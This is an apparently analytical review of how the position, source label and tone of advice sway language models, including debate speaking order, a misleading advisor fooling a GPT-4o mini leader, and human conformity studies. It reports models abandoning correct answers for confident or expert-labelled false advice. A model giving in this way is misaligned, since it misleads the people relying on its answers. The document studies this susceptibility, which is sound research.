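A chat model usually receives a system message, which holds standing instructions from a developer, and then a user message with the question. Because the system message comes first, studies that compare advice in the two messages often also change its position relative to the question. Ni separated these two changes in a further experiment on Qwen3.5-27B by placing the same paragraph of advice at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or between the answer options and the instruction to answer.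 The first two placements both put the advice before the question but in different messages, while the last two differ only in its position within the user message.

Ni used 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Without advice, Qwen got 0.9% of them wrong. The advice recommended the wrong option that Qwen was most likely to choose, with or without a supporting argument. It came in a note from "the session organiser", a named professor of the subject or "another participant", and was worded either confidently ("The answer is B") or with a hedge ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure"). The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

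| Advice and position | Organiser, confident | Organiser, hedged | Professor, confident | Professor, hedged | Participant, confident | Participant, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, system message | 19.9 | 7.2 | 20.1 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Bare, before question | 29.3 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Bare, after options | 49.9 | 12.2 | 45.7 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 6.6 |
| Argued, system message | 89.1 | 56.4 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 39.9 |
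| Argued, before question | 90.0 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| Argued, after options | 81.9 | 32.0 | 78.5 | 30.3 | 26.8 | 21.0 |

Advice without an argument led to the most wrong answers when it came after the options, just before Qwen answered. Averaged over the organiser and the participant, 21.7% of answers were wrong in that position, compared with 10.9% when the advice was in the system message. Advice that came with an argument led to the most wrong answers when it was placed before the question (67.2%, compared with 40.4% after the options).

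Every column of the table fits this pattern, but the size of the effect on bare advice varies widely. Moving bare advice from the system message to below the options added 30 points when the organiser was confident and 26 when the professor was, but only 2 to 7 points in the other four columns. The effect also nearly vanished when Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt and only confident advice. Bare advice then caused 13.2% errors from the system message, 12.5% before the question and 15.0% after the options. Ni still counts this as a replication, and the direction is the same. The result for argued advice replicated much more clearly, with errors of 59.2%, 61.5% and 37.4% in the same three positions.

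Putting the advice in the system message rather than the user message made little difference. At the same position, advice in the system message did slightly less harm, by 3.4 points when bare and 5.6 points when argued. If Qwen gave system messages special authority, one would expect advice there to do more harm. The length of the argued advice doesn't explain its effect either. When Ni replaced the false argument with everyday sentences about fog and soup, the error rate was 4 to 7 points lower than with bare advice.

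Ni found that a false argument harmed Qwen most when it came before the question. A system that pastes retrieved documents above the user's question would put any false argument they contain in that position. Other models may behave differently, since Ni tested only Qwen. Kumar and Chopra found that models vary greatly in how often they follow a bare note.

### Source and tone

In many studies, advice from an expert is also worded differently from advice from a peer. Ni varied the label and the wording separately. Attributing advice to the organiser or the professor instead of another participant raised errors by about 10 points when the advice came without an argument and 25 points when it came with one. Using a confident tone instead of a hedged one raised errors by 16 points without an argument and 27 with one. The difference between the organiser and the professor was less than two points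 on average.

It is sensible for Qwen to give hedged advice less weight and to trust a quiz organiser more, since the organiser may well have the answers. The size of the source's effect is harder to defend when the advice included an argument, because Qwen could judge the argument for itself. When a confident note containing the same false argument was placed after the options, it misled Qwen in 26.8% of cases if it came from a participant and 81.9% if it came from the organiser.

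### Before or after the model answers

Advice can also come as an objection to an answer the model has already given. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared such objections with a side-by-side choice. They paired each model's answer to a multiple-choice question with a different answer, and the reasoning behind it, from another model. In one version, a user replied with the other model's answer and reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers in a single prompt and had to pick the more accurate one.

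When their own answer was right, the eight models adopted a wrong alternative in 45% of cases on average if it came as a reply, and in 31% if they saw the two answers side by side. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (80.3% and 43.4%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (23.5% and 13.4%). GPT-4o mini adopted the wrong answer less often when it came as a reply (26.8%) than when the two were side by side (35.7%). All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

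Replies also produced more beneficial revision. When the model's own answer was wrong and the rival answer was right, the models switched in 66% of cases after a reply and in 56% when the answers were shown side by side. Kim and Khashabi subtract the harmful rate from the beneficial one and call the result a net gain in accuracy, which is 24.6 points for the side-by-side version and 21.1 for replies. The real gain is about half that, because only about half of the first answers were wrong. It also depends heavily on how often the first answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user disputes every answer, giving the right one whenever the model is wrong. At the same rates of switching, accuracy would fall by about 14 points in the side-by-side version and 23 points with replies.

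Besides timing, the two versions differ in that a reply comes from a user who disagrees, while the side-by-side prompt asks for a neutral comparison. Wording had a larger effect than the choice between the two versions. Models adopted the rival answer in 84.5% of cases when the user said only "The answer should be C", but in 24.1% when a more formal message gave the answer without reasons and asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis.

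*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models endorsed a false claim when it was part of the user's opening question and when it was a later objection. The study put 500 medical questions to five open models in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of cases when it came with the question and 6.99% when it came after a correct answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, with less than 1% either way. The first rate includes questions that the models could not have answered anyway, but this should make the gap smaller, so it probably doesn't explain it. However, Ping and colleagues acknowledge that SycEval, an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues using questions from the same collection, found that models yielded more often when the claim came with the question.

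The higher rate after an answer does not necessarily conflict with the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see that answer. They gave Gemma the same advice whether or not its answer was visible, while in the medical study the message meant something different after an answer. A user who rejects the model's answer after reading it gives stronger evidence of a mistake than one who offers an opinion in advance.

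Fabricated sources had opposite effects at the two times. The table shows how often the models endorsed the false claim.

| Support for the false claim | With the question | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Ping and colleagues found that models examined the invented evidence more closely in their written reasoning when it came after they had answered. A model that has just answered may more easily detect that a source contradicts what it learned in training. The pattern did not hold for every model. Adding one invented article to an unsupported objection raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B endorsed the claim from 7.91% to 12.55%, but lowered Mistral Small's rate from 14.76% to 4.56%.

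These results are consistent with Kim and Khashabi's finding that a reply persuades models more when it includes reasoning. A model can follow an argument and be persuaded by it, but to accept a citation it must trust a source it cannot read.

A model's own earlier verdicts in a conversation can also influence its next one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals, after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers moved the next verdict towards the prevailing answer by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was uncertain. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and five skewed verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start or end of a long conversation or were spread through it. The effect could matter for a model that checks many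 advisors' reports in one session, although nobody in the study was advising the model. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item.

### Who speaks first in a debate

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model speaks first, using ten pairings of a strong and a weak model on 798 questions from four benchmarks. Each debate had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds, with the strong model either first or last, and then settled the answer by majority vote.

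The strong model had more influence when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the debate ended on one of the two, the strong model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The debates reached the right answer 68.8% of the time with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last, compared with 62.3% for the strong model alone.

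A 21-point change in influence changed accuracy by only 2.3 points, partly because the influence figures cover about 45% of the questions. The strong model's answer therefore prevailed on roughly 9 more questions in every 100 when that model spoke first. The effect on accuracy was smaller still because on some of those questions both models were wrong, and on others the weak model was right.

Xu and colleagues' result, which they call a first-speaker bias, doesn't show that models give extra weight to whoever speaks first, because speaking order determines which answers each model has read. In the first round, only the first speaker answers without having read another answer. If the strong model speaks first, both weak copies read its answer before giving theirs. If it speaks last, it reads the answers of two weak copies that haven't seen its own and will usually agree with each other.

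This difference can produce a large effect of order by itself. Suppose that the strong and weak models disagree, that each weak copy adopts the strong model's answer 60% of the time after reading it, and that the group votes after one round. If the strong model speaks last and keeps its answer, it loses two to one every time. If it speaks first, it loses only when both copies resist, so it wins in

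1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

of the votes. Nobody in this example favours early speakers. Further rounds would let a strong model that spoke last win some of the votes back, which fits the 58.8% that Xu and colleagues found.

The strong model was at a disadvantage when it spoke last partly because it deferred too easily. When the researchers told it to be less agreeable, its influence when speaking last rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The strong model also lost less influence by speaking last when it was much more capable than the weak model.

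Debates seem to vary widely in how much they can change after the first answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that members ended on their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases across six settings. In such groups, the first answers would largely decide the outcome. The debates run by Xu and colleagues must have involved more persuasion, because a strong model that spoke after two opponents could win only if at least one of them changed its answer.

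### When later opinions count for more

A good way to separate the effect of order from that of independence is to have every model answer privately before it reads the others' answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. After each model had worked out its own answer, all the models read a list of everyone's answers and updated their own at the same time. The researchers changed only the order of the list, and the groups were more accurate when the right answers came last.

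Putting right answers last raised accuracy on both logic and geometry questions, by 22.8 points for the small model Qwen2.5-3B and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o mini. The paper states in one sentence that the opposite order gave the best results, but its figures and conclusions favour putting right answers last. Using this order in practice requires already knowing which answers are right. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried putting the answer with the most agreement last, which raised accuracy on the logic questions by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 2 points for GPT-4o mini.

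These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that speaking first in a debate shapes the answers others give later. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, those answers already existed, so being first on the list brought no such advantage. The comparison supports the view that early speakers gain influence because others answer after hearing them, but the two studies also used different models and questions, which could explain the difference.

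Later speakers can also do better because they know more. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three copies of Qwen3.5-9B with different invented personalities planned a day trip. They took turns proposing itineraries, and the other two voted on each one. Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of disagreement, and repeated each meeting with the participants in different speaking orders. The group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first when preferences conflicted at least partly, but position made no clear difference when everyone wanted similar things.

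Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use what earlier proposals and votes had revealed about the others' wishes. Most of the first participant's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views, which supports this suggestion. A later speaker does well to adapt to the group when planning a trip, because there is no right answer, but the same behaviour in a debate about facts could spread an error.

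The first item in a list can also have the most influence. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of three news articles about abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against) and asked for a balanced summary. The summaries scored as closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but the difference was small, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect.

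### A misleading advisor in the group

Speaking order can matter a great deal when one participant is trying to mislead the others. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) at Hamburg University of Technology studied this in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. A "leader" running on GPT-4o mini had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from advisors running on the same model. The correct friction factor is 64/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. Supportive advisors tried to solve the problem, while a misleading advisor insisted on 25/Re, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of 0.32.

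Without a warning about misleading advice in its instructions, the leader accepted the wrong method from a single misleading advisor in every trial. The table shows how often it did so with the warning, based on about 30 trials per row.

| Advisors, in speaking order | Leader misled |
|---|---|
| Misleading | 43.3% |
| Supportive, misleading | 0% |
| Misleading, supportive | 30% |
| Supportive, misleading, misleading | 0% |
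| Misleading, supportive, misleading | 26.7% |
| Misleading, misleading, supportive | 10% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 46.7% instead of 30% for the third row, but both figures are far above zero. Wiesmeier and colleagues conclude that the first contribution anchors the leader's reasoning. Another explanation is that a supportive advisor that speaks second has already read the false method and may adopt it. The researchers could test this by having the supportive advisor write its answer in private and then revealing the answers in different orders.

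The leader's own reasoning also seems to have helped. With one misleading advisor, the leader rejected the wrong method in 47% of trials when instructed to be concise, and in up to 87% otherwise. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that a leader with more room to write is more likely to solve the problem itself before considering the advice. This would fit Ni's finding that a correct worked solution already in the prompt protects a model's answer.

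Wiesmeier and colleagues also changed how the leader identified its advisors, which were normally numbered. When a misleading advisor spoke first, a supportive one second and another misleading one third, making them all anonymous raised the rate at which the leader was misled from 26.7% to 77%. They therefore advise against anonymity. But giving these advisors names or calling them experts also raised the rate substantially, so the low rate with numbered advisors may be unusual.

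The experiments on speaking order used only GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, and a stronger leader may not need this protection. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini never accepted the wrong method from a single misleading advisor, although GPT-4o solved the problem correctly only 62% of the time.

### Why position matters inside a model

Language models often retrieve information better from the beginning or end of a long text than from the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, traced this to both what training rewards and how the models process text. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch to recall lists of 64 words.

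Models that had to recall only the last few words learned to favour recent ones. This suggests that recency effects arise when training makes recent text more useful. Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly but tended to start from the beginning. When the GPT-2 models had to do both tasks, they recalled words at the two ends of the list better than those in the middle.

The preference for the beginning is more surprising, because recalling a whole list makes every word equally important. Part of the explanation may be causal masking, a rule in most language models that lets each position in a text draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a text of *T* positions, the number that can draw on position *k* is

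*T* − *k* + 1

When a model reads a list of 64 words from beginning to end, all 64 positions can draw on the first word, but only the last position can draw on the last word. Salvatore and colleagues found a strong preference for early words in a recurrent network, an older design that also reads from beginning to end. They found no such preference in T5, which can read its input in both directions. The two designs differ in other ways, so this comparison supports reading direction as the explanation but doesn't prove it.

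Attention sinks are another part of the explanation. Attention heads are the components of a language model that control how much each position draws on the others, and some of them give most of their attention to the first position, even when it carries little meaning. When the researchers disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, the models recalled the beginning of the list less well, and the GPT-2 models often recalled the rest less well. Recall of only the last few words hardly changed. Disrupting whole layers is imprecise, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage. Llama, the largest of the three models, had a weaker preference for the two ends of the list.

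These experiments test whether a model recalls a word, not whether it believes a claim, so they explain the influence of advice only indirectly. They also can't account for every effect of order. Temkit found that the position of earlier verdicts in a conversation made no difference. In a debate, speaking order changes what the participants write as well as where it appears.

Causal masking may explain Ni's results. The model processes each word using only the words before it, so an argument can affect how it processes the question and options only if the argument comes first. A bare "The answer is B" works differently, because B refers to nothing until the options appear. This explanation is a guess, since Ni measured only the model's answers. If it is right, the position of an argument should have less effect on a model that can read its whole prompt in both directions.

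## Named and anonymous sources in human groups

A group can use anonymity in two ways to limit the influence of bad advice. It can hide the advisor's identity, as when a journal sends an author an unsigned review, so that the decision-maker has only the content to judge. Or it can hide the decision-maker's answer, as in a secret ballot, so that nobody learns who followed whose advice.

Hiding a person's answer from the group should weaken normative influence, because a hidden answer can't win approval or draw ridicule. It should leave informational influence intact, since the others' answers are still evidence. Hiding the advisor's identity should stop people deferring to rank, fame or friendship, but it also removes evidence about how competent the advisor is.

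### Hiding the decision-maker's answer

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students at New York University with Asch's line-matching task. Each student made 36 comparisons, half of them from memory. In 24 of the 36 comparisons, three other people appeared to agree on a wrong answer.

In the face-to-face condition, the other three group members were confederates who spoke aloud in the same room. In the anonymous condition, four students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. An accomplice controlled a panel of lights that each student believed showed the answers of Subjects 1, 2 and 4. All four students believed they were Subject 3. A third condition kept the anonymous arrangement and offered a pair of Broadway tickets to each member of the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest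 errors.

Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers. The table shows how many times out of 24, on average, students gave the group's wrong answer.

| Condition | Nothing written | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | 7.08 | not tested | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, group reward | 12.47 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

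Making the answers anonymous reduced errors by only 16%. Asch's participants made less than one error on average when they judged the lines alone, so most of the group's influence remained. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the remainder to informational influence, but they may have overestimated it, because many students in the anonymous condition did not realise that the others couldn't identify their answers.

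The 16% reduction is uncertain. Deutsch and Gerard report that a difference this large would arise by chance only one time in a thousand, which is hard to believe with 13 students in each condition. That result would require a standard deviation of less than one error among students in the same condition, but some of Asch's participants never yielded and others nearly always did. Besides changing who could see the answers, the partitions also removed the confederates' faces and voices.

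The group reward more than doubled the errors, to 52% of the critical comparisons. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, without prompting, that they felt an obligation to the others, and nobody in the unrewarded anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that belonging to a group, even one as artificial as this, greatly increases normative influence. Yet conforming to a wrong answer hurt the group, because each student's errors counted against it whatever the others had said. The reward may also have convinced students that the others were looking carefully, which would add to informational influence. When Franzen and Mader instead paid participants for their own right answers, conformity was lower.

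Writing an answer down first reduced errors far more than hiding it. Writing it on an unsigned sheet of paper cut errors by about three-quarters in both conditions. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students thought others might see the sheet, and so felt publicly committed to their answers. Writing it on an erasable pad that only the student would see cut errors by a third. Commitment to a first answer suited this task because that answer was almost always right.

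In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) analysed 125 Asch-type experiments and found that the effect of a larger majority depends on whether people answer in public or in private. In one experiment that Bond reviews, Insko and colleagues had 203 students judge colours against a majority of one or four people. The larger majority made the most difference when the answers were public. This fits the idea that people don't mind openly disagreeing with one person but feel awkward disagreeing with several.

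### Group membership in public and in private

Abrams and colleagues varied who the advisors were and who could hear the participant's answer. The teaching summary *Abrams et al (1990)* describes their experiment, in which 50 psychology students matched lines after hearing three confederates answer. The experimenter introduced the confederates either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. Some participants answered aloud. The experimenter asked others to write down everyone's responses, supposedly so that she could run the computer, and they recorded their own answer without announcing it. The confederates were wrong on nine of the 18 trials, and the table shows how often participants gave the same wrong answer.

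| Participant's answer | Psychology students | Ancient history students |
|---|---|---|
| Aloud | 5.23 of 9 (58%) | 0.75 of 9 (8%) |
| Written privately | 3.00 of 9 (33%) | 2.33 of 9 (26%) |

Soffer and colleagues, who adapted this design for language models, give 32% as the human conformity rate when no group is named. According to the teaching summary, 32% is the rate across all four conditions (138 of 432 answers), and every participant heard a group label. The experiment therefore can't show whether, compared with unlabelled strangers, people conform more to their own group, less to another group, or both.

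The label made a difference of 50 percentage points when participants answered aloud. When they wrote their answers privately, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. So the label mostly changed what people were willing to say in front of the others. If psychology students had thought that historians were worse at judging lines, the label should have mattered in private too.

When participants answered privately, their conformity to fellow psychology students fell from 58% to 33%, but their conformity to the historians rose from 8% to 26%. Participants may have wanted to be seen disagreeing with outsiders, even when they privately suspected that the outsiders were right. Each condition had only about 12 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that privacy does not always make people more independent.

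### Trusted and distrusted sources

A source's reputation can be evidence of its accuracy. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication. For instance, some booklets attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others attributed the same text to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

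The main results come from 61 students who attended all three sessions and each read four articles. The figures are net changes, the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage in which it moved away.

| Period | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading to just after | +23.0 | +6.6 |
| Just after reading to four weeks later | −10.7 | +7.4 |
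| Whole period | +12.3 | +14.0 |

The source's name affected what students accepted but had little effect on what they learned. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one. The effect on acceptance varied by topic. The trusted source led by 36 points on submarines, but a gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine on the future of cinemas.

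Four weeks later the advantage of the trusted source had disappeared. Psychologists call a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted message the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the source no longer came to mind when students thought about the topic, so it no longer gave them a reason to reject the claim. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because 55% of the students who had not initially shared a distrusted source's view could still name that source after four weeks, down from 93%.

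The experiment is better evidence that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closes over time than that distrusted messages become more persuasive. The researchers tested whether the two changes over the four weeks differed, but they did not test the 7.4-point rise on its own, and they had no group that read nothing. Some later reviewers considered the sleeper effect too unreliable to be worth studying. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available experiments and found that the effect does occur, but only if both the arguments and the reason for distrust strongly influence people at first. The rise is larger when people are able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learn of the reason for distrust after reading it.

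The timing of a warning about bad advice matters. Kumkale and Albarracín describe a series of 17 experiments in which Pratkanis and colleagues found that the sleeper effect mostly appeared when the warning came after the message rather than before it. A correction at the end of a persuasive article, where Hovland and Weiss named the source, may work at first but lose its effect while readers still remember the arguments.

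### "AI" and "expert" labels

Neither Abrams and colleagues nor Hovland and Weiss included unlabelled advice, so they could not measure the effect of hiding the source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) included it in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They asked 285 American adults to rate advice on decisions such as paying off credit-card debt. Each piece of advice came in three styles with the same facts and recommendation: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the measured tone of a financial planner, or the chattiness of an online forum. Participants saw the matching source label, no label or a wrong one. ChatGPT wrote the AI version and the researchers wrote the other two, so no financial planner wrote the "expert" version.

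The style of the advice affected ratings more than the source label did. Without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. Correct labels made a detectable difference on only one measure, how well the advice fitted the situation. Wrong labels raised the AI text's ratings for fit and overall quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

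Removing the label did little to hide the source, because the text still revealed much about it. In Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment further, three people who had not seen the intended labels identified the style correctly in 91.7% of their judgements. When participants ranked the three versions side by side without labels, 47.8% put the planner's style first, almost the same as the 47.4% across all conditions. Hiding the source of advice may therefore require rewriting the text as well as removing the name.

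Compared with no label, the expert label still raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21, whichever style the text was in. The "AI" label made no detectable difference. Only 7% of participants said that the displayed source had influenced their ranking. These self-reports are weak evidence, since Koehler and Beauregard's students also misjudged how much advice had influenced them.

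Kapadia and colleagues suggest in the first paper that an "AI" label makes people scrutinise advice more closely, because differences in style stood out most under that label. The second paper gives little support for this, since the effect of style showed no sign of depending on the label across seven outcomes. Neither paper shows whether labels help wrong advice to succeed, because all three versions gave the same vetted recommendation and participants only said what they would do.

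In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a human.

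Participants rated the AI advisor as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the figures are too imprecise to show that AI advice had no effect. It could have reduced donations by about £10 compared with no advice, or increased them slightly.

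Two features of the advice explain the mismatch between ratings and donations. The amounts suggested averaged £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from human advisors, so people who followed either would have given about the same. The AI also affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors, and an advisor who agrees gives people little reason to change their minds. A favourable opinion of an advisor is therefore a poor measure of how much the advisor changes people's decisions.

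The study does not isolate the effect of the label either, because the AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, and a third of the people who talked to a human did not believe they were talking to one. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to advice from machines.

### The Delphi method

Some groups hide both the advisors and the answers on purpose. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for questions that experts can answer only by judgement. In a paper published in 1963, Dalkey and Helmer described using it with seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. A typical Delphi survey works as follows:

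1. A facilitator chooses the experts and sends them all the same question.
2. Each expert answers alone, often with reasons.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, such as the median and the spread of the answers, with some of the reasons but no names.
4. Each expert keeps or revises their answer.
5. The facilitator repeats the third and fourth steps until the answers settle, then reports the median or average as the group's view.

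Experts in an anonymous survey of this kind can't defer to the most eminent member, because they don't know who gave which answer. They can also change their minds without losing face. They still learn what the majority thinks, so informational influence remains.

Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), reviewed experiments on the method's accuracy. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers combine separate individual answers. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Compared with groups that talked freely, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi showed no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group.

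These tallies don't show that anonymity makes groups more accurate. Members of a statistical group never hear from one another, so they are at least as anonymous as a Delphi panel, and anonymity can't explain Delphi's advantage over them. The feedback and the chance to revise probably do. The comparison with ordinary discussion can't isolate the effect of anonymity, because feedback and repetition differ too. The evidence from that comparison is also weaker, because if the two methods were equally good, a split of five to one or wider, in either direction, would still occur in 22% of sets of six decided studies. The equivalent figure for the 12 to two split between Delphi and statistical groups is 1.3%.

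An editors' note, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, likewise says that it is hard to identify which parts of Delphi improve accuracy because there are too few validation studies. A direct test of anonymity would run the same rounds of feedback twice, once with names on the answers and once without. Rowe and Wright add that laboratory versions of the method differ in important ways from the original, so even a clear laboratory result might not apply to real panels.

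*Delphi Critique* more harshly describes the agreement Delphi produces as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The objection has some merit, because experts who move towards an unexplained median may be following a majority much as Asch's participants did. Anonymity also gives the facilitator much power. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information because the experts never meet. A careless or dishonest facilitator could report a false median, and no expert could check it by asking the others.

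### What names are worth

Names are valuable when they carry real information about competence. Suppose a decision-maker answers 70% of two-option questions correctly, and that half of the available advisors are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time. If the advisors are anonymous, the decision-maker does best to follow whoever turns up, and will be right 75% of the time. If names reveal which advisors are better, the decision-maker can follow those and ignore the rest, and will be right

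0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%

of the time. (This leaves out how sure the decision-maker is on each question.)

The benefit depends on the names being genuine. Suppose impostors who always give the wrong answer hold a share *f* of the trusted names. Following a trusted name then beats ignoring all advice only if 0.9(1 − *f*) is greater than 0.7, so impostors must hold less than 22% of those names.

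Names also make advisors accountable, because careless advice can damage a named advisor's reputation. People can learn from experience whom to trust only if they can recognise each advisor. When Jaquiery and Yeung's participants got feedback, they learned to choose the more accurate advisor. Names also help people judge whether sources are independent, since three unsigned notes that agree may all come from the same person.

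The argument against naming sources is that people respond to details unrelated to accuracy. In the experiment by Abrams and colleagues, a shared university subject changed what students said about the length of a line. An expert label made a source seem more knowledgeable even when no expert had written the advice. Naming sources can also discourage good advisors from speaking up, since a junior member may hesitate to sign an answer that contradicts the head of department.

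A group can keep its sources partly anonymous. In a Delphi survey, the facilitator knows who the experts are but doesn't attach names to their answers, so the experts can be held accountable for their work without swaying one another by rank. A group can also replace an advisor's name with facts that bear on accuracy, such as how often the advisor has been right on similar questions. Designers who remove model names from debates between language models could do the same. Someone other than the advisor has to keep the record of identities or past accuracy.

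## Labels of expertise and rank in language models

In the financial advice experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, an expert label made people slightly more willing to follow advice. A similar label is enough to make many language models replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers measure the effect by changing only the stated source of the advice.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj tested Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes/no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ asks about a short passage, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. After each question, the prompt gave an answer from friends, experts or other language models. The group had one, three, five or nine members, who all gave the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the group's label.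 The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had recommended it.

| Dataset | No advice (range across models) | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10.3% to 12.3% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 3.7% to 11.3% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13.3% to 38.3% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine models. The relative gap between experts and models is larger than it looks, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and a tested model that would have given it anyway counts as following the advice. On BoolQ, the tested models were wrong about 11% of the time without advice, so the nine experts added about 25 percentage points to the error rate and the nine models about 5.

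In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models under test usually kept the answers they had given without advice. When the person was an expert, they switched in about 7% of cases on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13% on ETHICS, and 91%, 95% and 81% of those switches, respectively, went to the expert's answer. When the person was a friend, only 40%, 38% and 28% of the switches went to the friend's answer, so the models seemed to favor another model's answer over a friend's. The paper's example prompt gives the person's answer first and the model's second. If every prompt used that order, it may account for some of the preference for a model over a friend, but not for the expert's advantage over the friend, because both of their answers came first.

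### An expert or most people

Ravikiran and Vohra used harder questions, which the models answered correctly only about half the time. They took 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages, picked one wrong option for each, and attributed it to different sources. One prompt read "A subject expert chose option X" and another read "Most people who saw this question chose option X." When the models had answered a question correctly without advice, they switched to the expert's wrong option in 41.1% of cases and to the majority's in 12.5%.

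As a control, some prompts had a neutral sentence in the same place: "This question was selected from an evaluation set." Accuracy was 49.9% with this sentence, about the same as with nothing added, and 30.0% with the sentence in which an expert names a wrong option. An extra sentence before the answer therefore does little to lower accuracy by itself. But the neutral sentence doesn't name an option, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from mentioning one. The comparison between the expert and the majority is better for that purpose, since both sentences name the same option.

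The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong option.

| Model | Another AI | Student | Most people | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |
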